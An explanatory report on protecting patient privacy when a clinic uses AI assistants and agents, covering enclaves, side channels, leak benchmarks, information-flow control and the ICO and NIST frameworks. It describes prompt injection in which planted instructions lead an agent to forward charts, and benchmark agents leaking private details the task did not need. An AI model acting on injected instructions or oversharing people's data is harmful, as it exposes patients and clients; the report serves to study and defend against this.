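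The same reasoning applies to Apple when it runs its own chips. Meta buys its main chips from other companies, so it has less control over the hardware, but it still writes the software. Each design strongly protects against outside attackers and individual employees. Its protection against the company's management, or against a government that can compel the company, depends on whether outsiders would notice a change.

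### Services for businesses

The clinic's supplier can't simply connect its records software to WhatsApp's enclaves. It might be able to use Apple's. Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* reports that developers can apply to use the model in apps with fewer than 2 million downloads. A clinic's own iPhone app could easily qualify, but records software on an office PC could not.

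OpenAI is testing a service that would suit the clinic better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Private Inference processes requests in attested enclaves that OpenAI should not be able to see into. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the product is in early (alpha) testing and has no announced price. OpenAI offers it alongside Zero Data Retention and Private Safety Processing. Together they would protect a message while the model uses it and afterwards, but as of early December an ordinary clinic can't count on getting access.

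Anthropic has taken a different approach with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026. Customers can keep logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, instead of leaving them with Anthropic for 30 days. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse recent activity and send any warnings directly to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. Customers can use the safeguards directly through Anthropic or through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds.

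Anthropic's announcement does not describe running the model in an enclave, so a clinic would still rely on the company's promises while the model processed a message. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for such an enclave, which would protect users' data and the model's parameters. *OpenPcc* describes the design as a high-level overview without an implementation others could use.

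Several smaller companies already sell access to models in enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. A secret could have leaked from other software that handled the request, so this doesn't establish that anyone broke Phala's enclaves. It is still a reason not to treat a supplier's claim to use enclaves as proof that nobody can read the messages.

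### What leaks around an enclave

An operator can often learn something about a request from the encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words in a message but usually not its length. A service that sends each word of a reply as soon as the model produces it can reveal the length of every word. Someone watching the connection might see words of three, three and eight letters, which fit "you are pregnant" but also "you are probably". A longer sequence fits fewer plausible sentences. The service can make the reply harder to guess by padding each piece to the same size, which increases traffic, or by sending several words together, which makes the reply appear less smoothly.

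Timing can reveal who sent a request, even through a relay. If the patient's phone contacts the relay at nine o'clock and a single request leaves the relay a moment later, anyone watching both sides can connect the two. Anderson and colleagues found that timing differences in Google's relay might identify users under particular conditions, though they rated the weakness hard to exploit. Google replied that many people use the system at once, which makes it difficult to match a request to a person.

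A relay hides a single request better than a series of requests from the same person. Suppose a million phones use a relay and 1,000 of them are active at any given moment. An attacker who controls a server sees a request about nausea and new tablets, and knows only that one of the 1,000 active phones sent it. A few days later, the attacker sees another request that clearly continues the same story. On average, only about one phone besides the patient's would have been active both times by chance.

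Caches that save a server from reprocessing the same text can also leak information. If different users share a cache, an attacker can submit a likely sentence and time the response. An unusually fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent the same words. *OpenPcc* cites research that recovered prompts through shared caches, and its design erases each request's cache before the reply leaves the server.

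Accounts and bills also create records. Google has one server check a phone's credentials and issue anonymous tokens, so that the servers running the model never receive the user's identity. Apple hides who sent each request, but Wombatech reports that Apple also counts requests against the user's iCloud account to enforce a daily limit, so some part of its system presumably records how much each person uses the service. WhatsApp can see that someone has opened Incognito Chat but not what they write, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

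A business customer usually has to identify itself to pay. If the customer is a clinic, the operator's records might show that it processed 40,000 tokens on Tuesday morning. This reveals little about any one patient, because all the patients share the clinic's account. But if it is a small fertility clinic, the operator can tell from its name alone what most of the messages are about.

An enclave also can't protect data that the model sends to an outside tool. If the assistant searches the web for side effects of the patient's tablets, the search company must receive the query in readable form. Google says no user data leaves its protected environment without the user's explicit intent or action. The system in *OpenPcc*, however, isn't designed to stop prompt injection, so an attacker could still use it to make a model in a working enclave send the patient's message to a stranger.

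## Limiting what AI agents can reach and pass on

An AI agent chooses which patient data to fetch and who receives it, so it could email a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person. A secure enclave doesn't control where the agent sends the data, and encryption would protect the email in transit but wouldn't stop the wrong recipient from reading it.

Suppose a receptionist asks the agent to move the patient's Thursday appointment to a day that suits the patient and to tell the outside booking service. The agent has to read the patient's message to find out which days suit her, and it might also pass her symptoms on to the booking service. The clinic needs protection against that mistake and against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a message to make the agent forward charts to an outside address.

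### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of a patient's medical data. The patient can expect to share it with a physician, but passing it to a bank's loan officer would violate the norms under which she shared it.

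*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the data moves. The clinic could write one of its rules in this form:

| Part | The clinic's rule |
|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic's scheduling agent |
| Recipient | The outside booking service |
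| Subject | The patient whose appointment is moving |
| Type of data | The old and new appointment times |
| Condition | A member of staff has asked for the change |

Changing one part of an information flow, such as the recipient, can make a proper flow improper. The booking service may receive the new time but not the reason for the change, while the patient's doctor may receive both. A filter that removed sensitive words regardless of recipient would therefore fail, because "morning sickness" belongs in the doctor's summary but not in the note to the booking service.

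The theory doesn't settle what the norms are. Some clinics let receptionists see why a patient is coming in, and others don't. Writing the rule in five parts shows where the clinics differ, but someone at each clinic still has to choose the rule.

### Leak rates when the model decides

The simplest way to apply such a rule is to include it in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Shao and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 with PrivacyLens, a set of scenarios in which a model takes the final step of a task, such as sending an email. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) also concludes from PrivacyLens that a model's answers to questions about privacy may not predict what it does when it acts. A clinic therefore can't test an agent just by asking it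 whether booking services should see diagnoses.

Those models are now old, and later tests use more realistic tasks. AgentDAM (2025) had agents work on realistic websites and checked whether they used private details that the task didn't need. *PrivacyFlow* criticises it for counting any use of those details as a leak, regardless of who received them. *CI-Work* (2026) tested workplace tasks that mixed details the recipient needed with sensitive ones they should not receive. Violation rates ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3. Models that passed on more of the necessary details tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4.

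The latest results come from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, found the candidate's background check and included it, although nobody had asked for it. The table shows half of the agents. A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.

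| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

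These rates don't estimate how often a clinic's agent would leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also worded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, for instance by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, and did not give the agents the privacy rules. The comparison between agents is more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, so the agents that leaked less did not do so by leaving work unfinished. The same model also leaked noticeably more in one framework than in another, so a clinic has to test the whole product, not just the model.

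Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of tasks. If each run had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, that figure would have been about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. A clinic could find many of these leaks by testing its own routine tasks in advance, though some would appear only after several attempts.

Agents were best at protecting information that is easily recognised as sensitive. On average they leaked 17% of credit-card details and 29% of US social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They were also relatively careful with medical conditions, but this is only partly reassuring for a clinic. A patient who asks for an appointment while her husband is at work has stated a preference, and it may be the detail she most needs the clinic to keep from him.

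Even a much better agent, one that leaked on only 1% of tasks, would make about two improper disclosures a day if the clinic gave it 200 tasks a day. Better instructions might reduce that number, but they can't guarantee that a particular diagnosis stays inside the clinic. That guarantee requires something other than the model to control where the information goes.

### Permissions, separate memories and confirmation

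Narrow permissions are the most direct control, because an agent that can't open a chart can't leak it, regardless of its instructions or any message from an attacker. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The ICO compares this to least privilege, the security principle of giving each user or program only the access its job requires.

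The clinic's scheduling agent needs tools to list free appointments and move bookings, but it doesn't need access to the patient's chart. The clinic can also restrict what data each tool accepts and where it sends that data. *ToolPrivacyBench* examines a common failure in which an agent uses a private detail for one step, then passes it to another tool that doesn't need it, sometimes in a free-text field. If the booking tool accepts only a reference number, a date and a time, the agent has nowhere to enter the patient's symptoms. If the tool can contact only the booking service, a planted instruction can't redirect its output to an attacker.

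Permissions control access to data but don't track where the data goes afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes them as a "gate" that either allows or denies access. If an agent is allowed to read messages and send emails, neither permission stops it from copying a message into an email.

Memory needs similar limits, because an agent that remembers one patient's details may use them while helping another. The clinic can keep a separate memory for each patient and have ordinary software, not the model, open the right one for each task. Some memories should be shared, such as the fact that the laboratory closes early on Fridays. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that without mandatory labels on stored memories, a system can't tell one user's preferences from information meant for a group, and leaks between sessions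 become the default. A note that a patient can't take a certain drug because she is pregnant should carry a label that keeps it out of other patients' sessions.

Confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The ICO gives the example of an agent that may buy things up to a set price but must ask before spending more. The clinic could let its agent move appointments within the same week but require approval before it sends anything outside the clinic. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should produce the approval screen, which should show the real address and the exact text. If the model summarised its own email as "appointment update", the receptionist might approve it without knowing that it mentioned morning sickness.

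### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, a method decades older than language models, extends these protections to data that an agent has already read. Each piece of data carries a label that stays with it as the agent uses it, and software outside the model checks the label before any tool sends the data on. One kind of label lists the people and organisations who may read the data. *Flowsh* (2026) states the resulting rule that data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

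| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| List of free appointments | Patient, doctor, reception, booking service |
| Patient's message | Patient, doctor, reception |
| Diagnosis | Patient, doctor |

When an agent combines data, only readers permitted to see every part may see the result. A note that contains an open appointment time and a diagnosis can go to the patient or the doctor. If the agent tries to send it to the booking service, the software blocks the call, regardless of the model's confidence that the service should have it.

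FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to the planner, the model that decides what the agent does next. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES keeps a label for everything the planner has seen so far and checks each tool call against it. The label covers who may receive the data (confidentiality) and whether the data came from a trustworthy source (integrity). A message from a stranger has low integrity, so it should not influence an action such as forwarding a chart.

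But a single label for the whole conversation quickly becomes too strict, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out. Once the planner has read the diagnosis, everything it writes carries the diagnosis's label, and it can't tell the booking service anything. FIDES and another 2025 design, CaMeL, avoid much of this problem by using two models, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

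In CaMeL, the receptionist's request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model receives the request but not the patient's message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the days that suit her, finds a free appointment, moves the booking and sends the new time to the booking service.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message and labels it with its source and its permitted readers.
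3. The interpreter gives the message to the second model, which has to return a list of days in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter finds a free appointment on one of those days. It labels the new time according to all the data that determined it.
5. Before it contacts the booking service, the interpreter checks every value in the note against the clinic's rules.

If the message contains a planted instruction to forward the patient's chart, the planning model never receives it, and the second model can't send anything. The attacker might still get the second model to return Monday instead of Wednesday, which would be a nuisance but would not disclose the chart.

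Applied strictly, the check in the last step would block the new time, because it depends on the patient's message, which the booking service may not read. The clinic has to write an exception that allows a date and time to go to the booking service regardless of which data determined them. Security researchers call this declassification. The exception is fairly safe here because choosing one of 40 free appointments reveals very little of what the patient wrote.

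Debenedetti and colleagues tested their CaMeL system on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with prompt injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, so staff at a clinic using it would have to finish slightly more tasks by hand. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, so a clinic that paid by the token would pay nearly three times as much for each task. The models they used are now more than a year old, so the completion rates may well be higher today.

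*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design, ELBA, and found that both resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without enforcing any rules about data flows. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner was apparently enough to stop them. The labels are still needed because an agent can also leak data without an attacker. The planning model might write a program that puts the diagnosis in the note because it seems helpful, and the separation between the two models would not stop it.

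Whether such a design passes the working test depends on who runs the interpreter. If the supplier runs it, the supplier can change the rules without anyone at the clinic noticing, whereas it can't loosen them on its own if the clinic runs the interpreter. In either case, the clinic needs an enclave or a local model to keep the text from the operator.

### Rules, broad tasks and tired users

Someone has to write the rules that the software enforces, and there may be many. A clinic with ten types of data, eight types of recipient and five possible conditions has 400 combinations. It can forbid everything it hasn't explicitly allowed, but then a missing rule can do harm. If a patient collapses and an ambulance crew asks for her medication list, the agent might refuse because no rule covers ambulance crews. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that cautious restrictions can stop agents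 from releasing information that a legitimate task requires. It argues that any exception should need authorisation from a policy that the software enforces while the agent runs.

Each label also has to cover the right amount of data. One label for a whole chart makes the patient's phone number as restricted as her diagnosis, while a label for every sentence takes far more work. A language model complicates this because it processes its input as one stream of text that may mix several sources. If the input includes a phone number and a diagnosis, the software can't easily determine which of them influenced a particular word of the output, so it has to treat both as influences.

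Some designs still rely on a model for the difficult decisions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares the agent's proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This avoids writing an exception for every case and catches a paraphrased diagnosis that a search for exact words would miss. But the protection is only as reliable as that model's judgement, which the labels were meant to replace.

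Tracking copied data can also miss what an agent's choices reveal. Suppose the clinic books 30 minutes for pregnant patients and ten for everyone else. The number 30 isn't copied from the chart, so a system that tracks only copied data lets it through. Anyone at the booking service who knows the policy can then infer that the patient is pregnant. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in FIDES's confidentiality guarantee and warns that an attacker can leak data this way efficiently. The software can close the gap by treating the appointment length as confidential too, but then the booking service can't receive it without another exception.

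Tasks that need broad access are difficult for every method. A doctor might ask an agent to search a year of messages for patients who should have had a follow-up, and the agent can't know in advance which charts matter. Many of the organisations the ICO consulted wanted people to choose in advance what an agent could reach, and some suggested opening more data as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred wider access from the start because it helps an agent perform better. As a compromise, the clinic could let the agent read many charts but give it no way to send anything outside. Its answer would go only to the doctor, who is already allowed to read all the charts.

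Leaving the unusual cases to a person does not fully solve these problems, because people get tired of confirming requests. A receptionist who has approved 60 harmless requests by lunchtime will probably not read the 61st very closely. Rules that settle the routine flows would help, because the agent would then need to ask only about the rest, and requests would be rare enough to stand out. A busy receptionist may still approve a harmful one, so the most damaging flows, such as sending a whole chart to an unknown address, are better blocked outright.

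### What regulators ask of agents

The summary of the ICO's January 2026 report, *Tech futures*, concludes that an agent's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies to it. Its examples of poor design include agents with no clear purpose, agents connected to databases they don't need, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. The report also places much of the responsibility on suppliers, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to maintain an agent's controls.

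On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked companies for evidence of how they handle personal data in agents, in a request that closed on 20 November. ICO official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 points on which the ICO wants evidence, including how companies separate users' sessions and keep tamper-evident logs of which agent took each action. The ICO also wants summaries that show people what an agent did and whose data it used.

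None of this is binding yet. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO has not chosen between the technical methods. In January it was unsure which measures would let agents do their work and still process data appropriately, and in October it acknowledged that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges". According to Hahn and Alva, Hong Kong's privacy regulator emphasises access controls and continuous risk assessment.

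The logs that the ICO is asking about could themselves create a privacy problem. A complete record of an agent's work at the clinic would put the patient's message, the parts of her chart the agent opened and the note it sent in one place. Labels could reduce the duplication. The log could record that the agent sent an appointment time to the booking service at 9:14, with a reference to the booking, and leave the patient's words in the medical record.

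## What the NIST framework says about privacy

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes results that organisations can aim for and, like the ICO, mostly leaves the choice of technical methods to them. Congress called for such a framework in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and in every sector. For the clinic's assistant, these include the operator that runs the model, the supplier that builds it into the records software, and the clinic itself.

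### How the framework is built

NIST measures a risk by how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The first part of the framework explains how to think about such risks, and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- **Valid and reliable:** it does its intended job accurately and consistently.
- **Safe:** it doesn't endanger people, property or the environment.
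- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and recovers from failures.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people can get information about it, and someone answers for its results.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can understand how it works and what its output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** its design helps to protect people's privacy.
- **Fair:** the organisations behind it keep harmful bias under control.

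Organisations have to balance these characteristics. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent but inaccurate. An example would be an assistant that kept every patient's messages secret but got drug doses wrong.

The second part, called the Core, divides the work of managing risk into four functions. Each function has numbered categories, which contain numbered subcategories.

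| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | A system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 5 | 18 |
| MEASURE | Testing the system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Deciding what to do about the risks and responding to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes an outcome; MEASURE 2.10, for example, is the tenth outcome in the second category of MEASURE. NIST says the Core is not a checklist, and an organisation can choose to pursue only some of its subcategories.

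Only two of the 72 subcategories, MAP 1.6 and MEASURE 2.10, mention privacy by name. GOVERN 1.2 includes it indirectly because it calls for organisations to build all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI into their policies, processes and practices.

### Section 3.6, "Privacy-Enhanced"

NIST explains the privacy characteristic in fewer than 200 words. It defines privacy as the norms and practices that help protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. These usually concern freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's ability to consent to disclosure or control parts of their identity, such as their body, data or reputation. The definition allows for both privacy by architecture and privacy by policy. An architecture that makes the patient's message unreadable to the operator limits observation, and a policy of asking her permission before sharing it lets her consent to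 disclosure.

The framework's strongest support for privacy by architecture is its statement that privacy values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control "generally should guide choices" about how organisations design, develop and deploy AI. An organisation that follows this advice will think about privacy before it builds anything, when it can still arrange for the operator never to receive a patient's name. But the values are broad. "Control" could mean an encryption key that only the clinic holds, or a settings page that the operator can change at any time.

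NIST adds that particular technical features can promote or reduce privacy, though it doesn't name any at that point. It also warns that AI can create new privacy risks by inferring people's identities or private information about them, such as a pregnancy inferred from morning sickness and folic acid.

NIST says that privacy-enhancing technologies and methods of minimising data, such as removing identifying details and aggregating certain model outputs, "can support design for privacy-enhanced AI systems". It doesn't say when an organisation should use them. Section 3.6 doesn't mention encryption, secure enclaves or running a model locally.

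It also doesn't specify whom the data needs protection from. Differential privacy in training, for example, doesn't hide later messages from the operator. An operator could therefore use a PET and describe its system as privacy-enhanced without addressing the clinic's main worry.

NIST cautions that PETs can make a system less accurate when data is sparse, which can affect fairness. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have the same rare disease. The noise added during training to hide each patient may also hide what those 30 have in common, so the model could be less accurate for them than for other patients. NIST also mentions a possible conflict between privacy and interpretability. Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but NIST says the decision about how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. The organisation should make that decision openly and be able to justify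 it.

### From requirements to measurement

MAP 1.6 applies before the system is built. It calls for the people involved to work out and understand the system's requirements, and for design decisions to consider effects on people as well as technical matters. NIST's sample requirement is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users."

MAP 1.6 gives a sample requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", which an engineer could not test a system against. "No employee of the operator can read a patient's message" would be much easier to test, and would rule out many designs. MAP 1.6 allows either requirement. The sample also covers only users, and in a clinic where doctors use an AI drafting assistant, the users are the doctors. The patient may not know that the assistant exists. NIST calls people in the patient's position "affected individuals", and a clinic that adapted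 the sample requirement would need to add them.

MEASURE 2.10 is the main privacy subcategory. It calls for an organisation to examine and document the privacy risks it identified under MAP. The wording is weaker than for some of the other characteristics:

| Characteristic | Subcategory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | MEASURE 2.5 | The organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable |
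| Safe | MEASURE 2.6 | It demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance |
| Secure and resilient | MEASURE 2.7 | It evaluates and documents security and resilience |
| Privacy-enhanced | MEASURE 2.10 | It examines and documents privacy risk |
| Fair | MEASURE 2.11 | It evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results |

MEASURE 2.10 sets no upper limit on risk, so an operator could meet it by recording that 400 of its employees can read patients' messages. MEASURE 2.6 at least requires an organisation to stay within a limit it sets itself. NIST doesn't explain the difference in wording, so it may not be deliberate.

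Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations start by measuring the most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure. A clinic, for example, can't measure whether an operator that promises Zero Data Retention discards each message, so by this standard it should document that risk. A list of unmeasurable risks would show the clinic which of its protections depend entirely on trust, and where a structural measure or outside evidence would help most.

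A company can achieve MEASURE 1.3 by using independent assessors or its own "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers". NIST recognises that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, and it would ideally have one group test a system and another verify the results. Neither recommendation amounts to outside verification. If the operator uses an internal team, the clinic also has to take the operator's word that the team is honest.

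### Treating a risk, accepting it or buying it from someone else

MANAGE 1.3 covers the response to high-priority risks. NIST lists four options, which in the clinic might look like this:

- **Mitigating:** the clinic's software removes the patient's name before sending the request.
- **Transferring:** the clinic's contract makes the supplier pay if messages leak.
- **Avoiding:** the clinic doesn't use the assistant for psychiatric patients.
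- **Accepting:** the clinic sends the full message and records its reasons.

Transferring a risk mostly changes who pays after a patient's diagnosis gets out, although a supplier that expects to pay may be more careful. Accepting a risk leaves the patient as exposed as before. Where a system's risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. But NIST leaves organisations, along with any laws or professional rules that apply, to determine which risks are acceptable.

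Under MANAGE 1.4, an organisation documents the risks that remain after mitigation, both for those who acquire the system from it and for end users. If the supplier did this thoroughly, the clinic would learn before signing the contract that the operator keeps readable logs. The patient neither acquires nor uses the assistant, so she would receive no equivalent information under this subcategory. MANAGE 4.3 does include affected communities, but it concerns communication about incidents and errors, and the harm may have happened by the time they are told.

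GOVERN 6 covers third parties, which matters to a clinic that owns neither the model nor the servers. GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on the risks from other companies' software and data, including risks to people's rights. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk outside system fails. MANAGE 3.1 adds regular monitoring of third-party risks.

NIST says that everyone who develops, deploys or uses a system should manage its risks, so the clinic can't leave that to its supplier. It also acknowledges that developers may not be open about how they measured risk, and may tolerate more or less of it than their customers would. The framework gives the clinic no way to force an operator to answer questions. If the operator refuses, the clinic can record the refusal, negotiate or buy from someone else.

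### The Playbook's suggestions

NIST publishes an online companion called the Playbook, which suggests actions for each subcategory. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook on that function, has eight main suggestions for MEASURE 2.10:

1. Ask users and affected groups which privacy values matter in the setting.
2. Document how the organisation collects, uses, manages and discloses sensitive personal information.
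3. Measure how easily someone could identify individuals or groups in the data.
4. Set access controls for sensitive data, including who may use it and for how long.
5. Monitor internal queries for patterns that single out one person's records.
6. Monitor disclosures of sensitive information and inferences about sensitive traits.
7. Use techniques such as differential privacy when sharing information about datasets publicly.
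8. Work with privacy experts, users and others to choose suitable measures of differential privacy.

Most of these would fail the working test for privacy by architecture, because the operator writes the records, sets the permissions and watches the queries, and could stop without anyone noticing. They can still prevent harm. The fifth, for example, might catch an employee who narrows a search from women in their thirties to one postcode and then to one medication, until only a neighbour's record is left. Differential privacy is the most structural measure on the list, but NIST suggests it for publishing information about datasets, which the clinic's assistant doesn't do.

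For the third suggestion, NIST names three measures. A table has k-anonymity if every record shares its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 5, anyone who searches a clinic's table for a 34-year-old woman in a given postcode finds at least five matching records. If all of them list a pregnancy, the search still reveals that she is pregnant, so l-diversity also requires at least *l* different sensitive values in each group. Even then, four of five matching records might list a pregnancy, compared with one in 50 across the whole clinic, and the searcher could infer that she is probably pregnant. t-closeness limits how far the mix of sensitive values in a group can differ from the mix in the whole table.

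All three suit tables with fixed columns, which a patient's message doesn't have. A clinic that calculated k-anonymity for its appointment list would learn little about the privacy risk in patients' messages.

The Playbook goes further than the framework on openness. For MEASURE 1.1, it suggests testing whether a system is "functioning as claimed" and justifying each decision not to measure a risk. For MEASURE 1.3, it suggests checking that assessors have enough independence and resources. It also suggests documenting how far people affected by a system can test it themselves. An operator following this last suggestion would have to consider what evidence it could offer outsiders.

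Privacy is easy to overlook among the Playbook's many suggestions. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the US privacy group EPIC, sorts the Playbook's actions for MEASURE into four recommendations. The one about which qualities to improve lists validity, reliability, transparency, accountability, safety, security and fairness, but not privacy, although most of the actions for MEASURE 2.10, on privacy risk, appear under it.

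### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. On 26 July 2024, NIST released one for generative AI, which produces text or images. According to *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, published by the law firm Hunton, the profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including risks to data privacy and information security.

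The Profile warns that models may leak personal information memorised from their training data, and may correctly infer sensitive facts that were not in that data. For the framework's MEASURE 2.10 subcategory, it suggests deliberately attacking the model to see whether it reveals training data or personal information, or discloses whether a particular person's data was used to train it. It also suggests checking that developers have removed duplicates from the training data.

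The Profile also suggests monitoring generated content for personal information (MAP 4.1) and using anonymisation, differential privacy or other privacy-enhancing technologies to make that content harder to link to individuals (MEASURE 2.2). It suggests that organisations include data privacy in their checks before buying a generative AI system (GOVERN 6.1).

These suggestions are more specific than the framework's, and a clinic that fine-tuned a model on patients' messages would have good reason to follow them. They are less helpful for messages the clinic sends to a finished model, which the operator may still store in readable form. The clinic can use the entry on purchasing to ask about this storage, but the entry sets no standard for an acceptable answer.

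### Two readings of the framework

NIST's guidance gives some support to two readings. One is that NIST favours design measures, so an operator that relies only on promises is disregarding its advice. The other is that NIST is neutral between design measures and policy as long as an organisation manages its risks and keeps good records.

| Question | Text that favours design measures | Text that is neutral |
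|---|---|---|
| What should guide the choice of safeguards? | Privacy values should guide choices about design | The framework is "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" |
| When should the work begin? | Ideally, at the planning and design stage | Once governance is in place, organisations may perform the functions in any order |
| Which measures should an organisation use? | PETs and data minimisation can support privacy-enhanced design | Organisations may select from the categories and subcategories |
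| How much risk may remain? | Deployment should stop if the risk is unacceptable | NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance" |

Two operators could protect users' messages in different ways and both truthfully say that they follow the framework. Suppose one runs its model in a secure enclave that outsiders can check, while the other keeps readable messages for 30 days and relies on staff rules to protect them. The second operator could state a general privacy requirement under MAP 1.6, describe the risk of staff misuse under MEASURE 2.10 and have an internal team review it under MEASURE 1.3. It could then accept the remaining risk under MANAGE 1.3 and document it for customers under MANAGE 1.4.

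The neutral reading therefore better describes what the framework commits an organisation to. The passages that favour design are mostly in the explanatory first part, and even there NIST qualifies them with words such as "generally" and "can". The design reading still has some force, because an operator that never considered whether it needed readable messages would be ignoring section 3.6. An operator that considered an enclave and rejected it for stated reasons would not be ignoring it. A clinic can use the framework to ask for those reasons, but not to insist on an enclave.

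NIST made the framework flexible partly so that it would work for any AI technology and under any country's laws. A museum's audio guide and a psychiatric clinic's assistant need very different protection, and a small organisation can't do everything a large one can. NIST also says that people don't yet agree on reliable ways to measure many AI risks, and that trying to eliminate every risk can waste resources needed for the worst ones. A rule written in January 2023 that required a particular PET might already look dated.

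These are good reasons not to prescribe one technology for everybody, but weaker reasons not to require a minimum result, such as telling customers plainly who can read their data. That requirement would suit the museum and the clinic equally well. Without a minimum, a buyer can't compare two suppliers by asking whether they follow the AI RMF.

Profiles could solve part of this problem. An organisation can write a Current Profile of what it does now and a Target Profile of what it wants to achieve, then work on the differences. Hospitals could set a shared target that no operator's staff can read patients' messages. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which would point operators towards specific practices. The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so the finished profile may be relevant to clinics and their suppliers.

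### What gives a voluntary framework force

NIST can't fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF, but state legislatures can attach legal consequences to following it. ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists Colorado, Texas and Virginia as states with such provisions, but Virginia's governor vetoed the bill there in March 2025.

The Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with a similar defence for companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF or a comparable standard. Legislators postponed that law before it took effect, so a company hoping to use the defence would need to check the current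 text.

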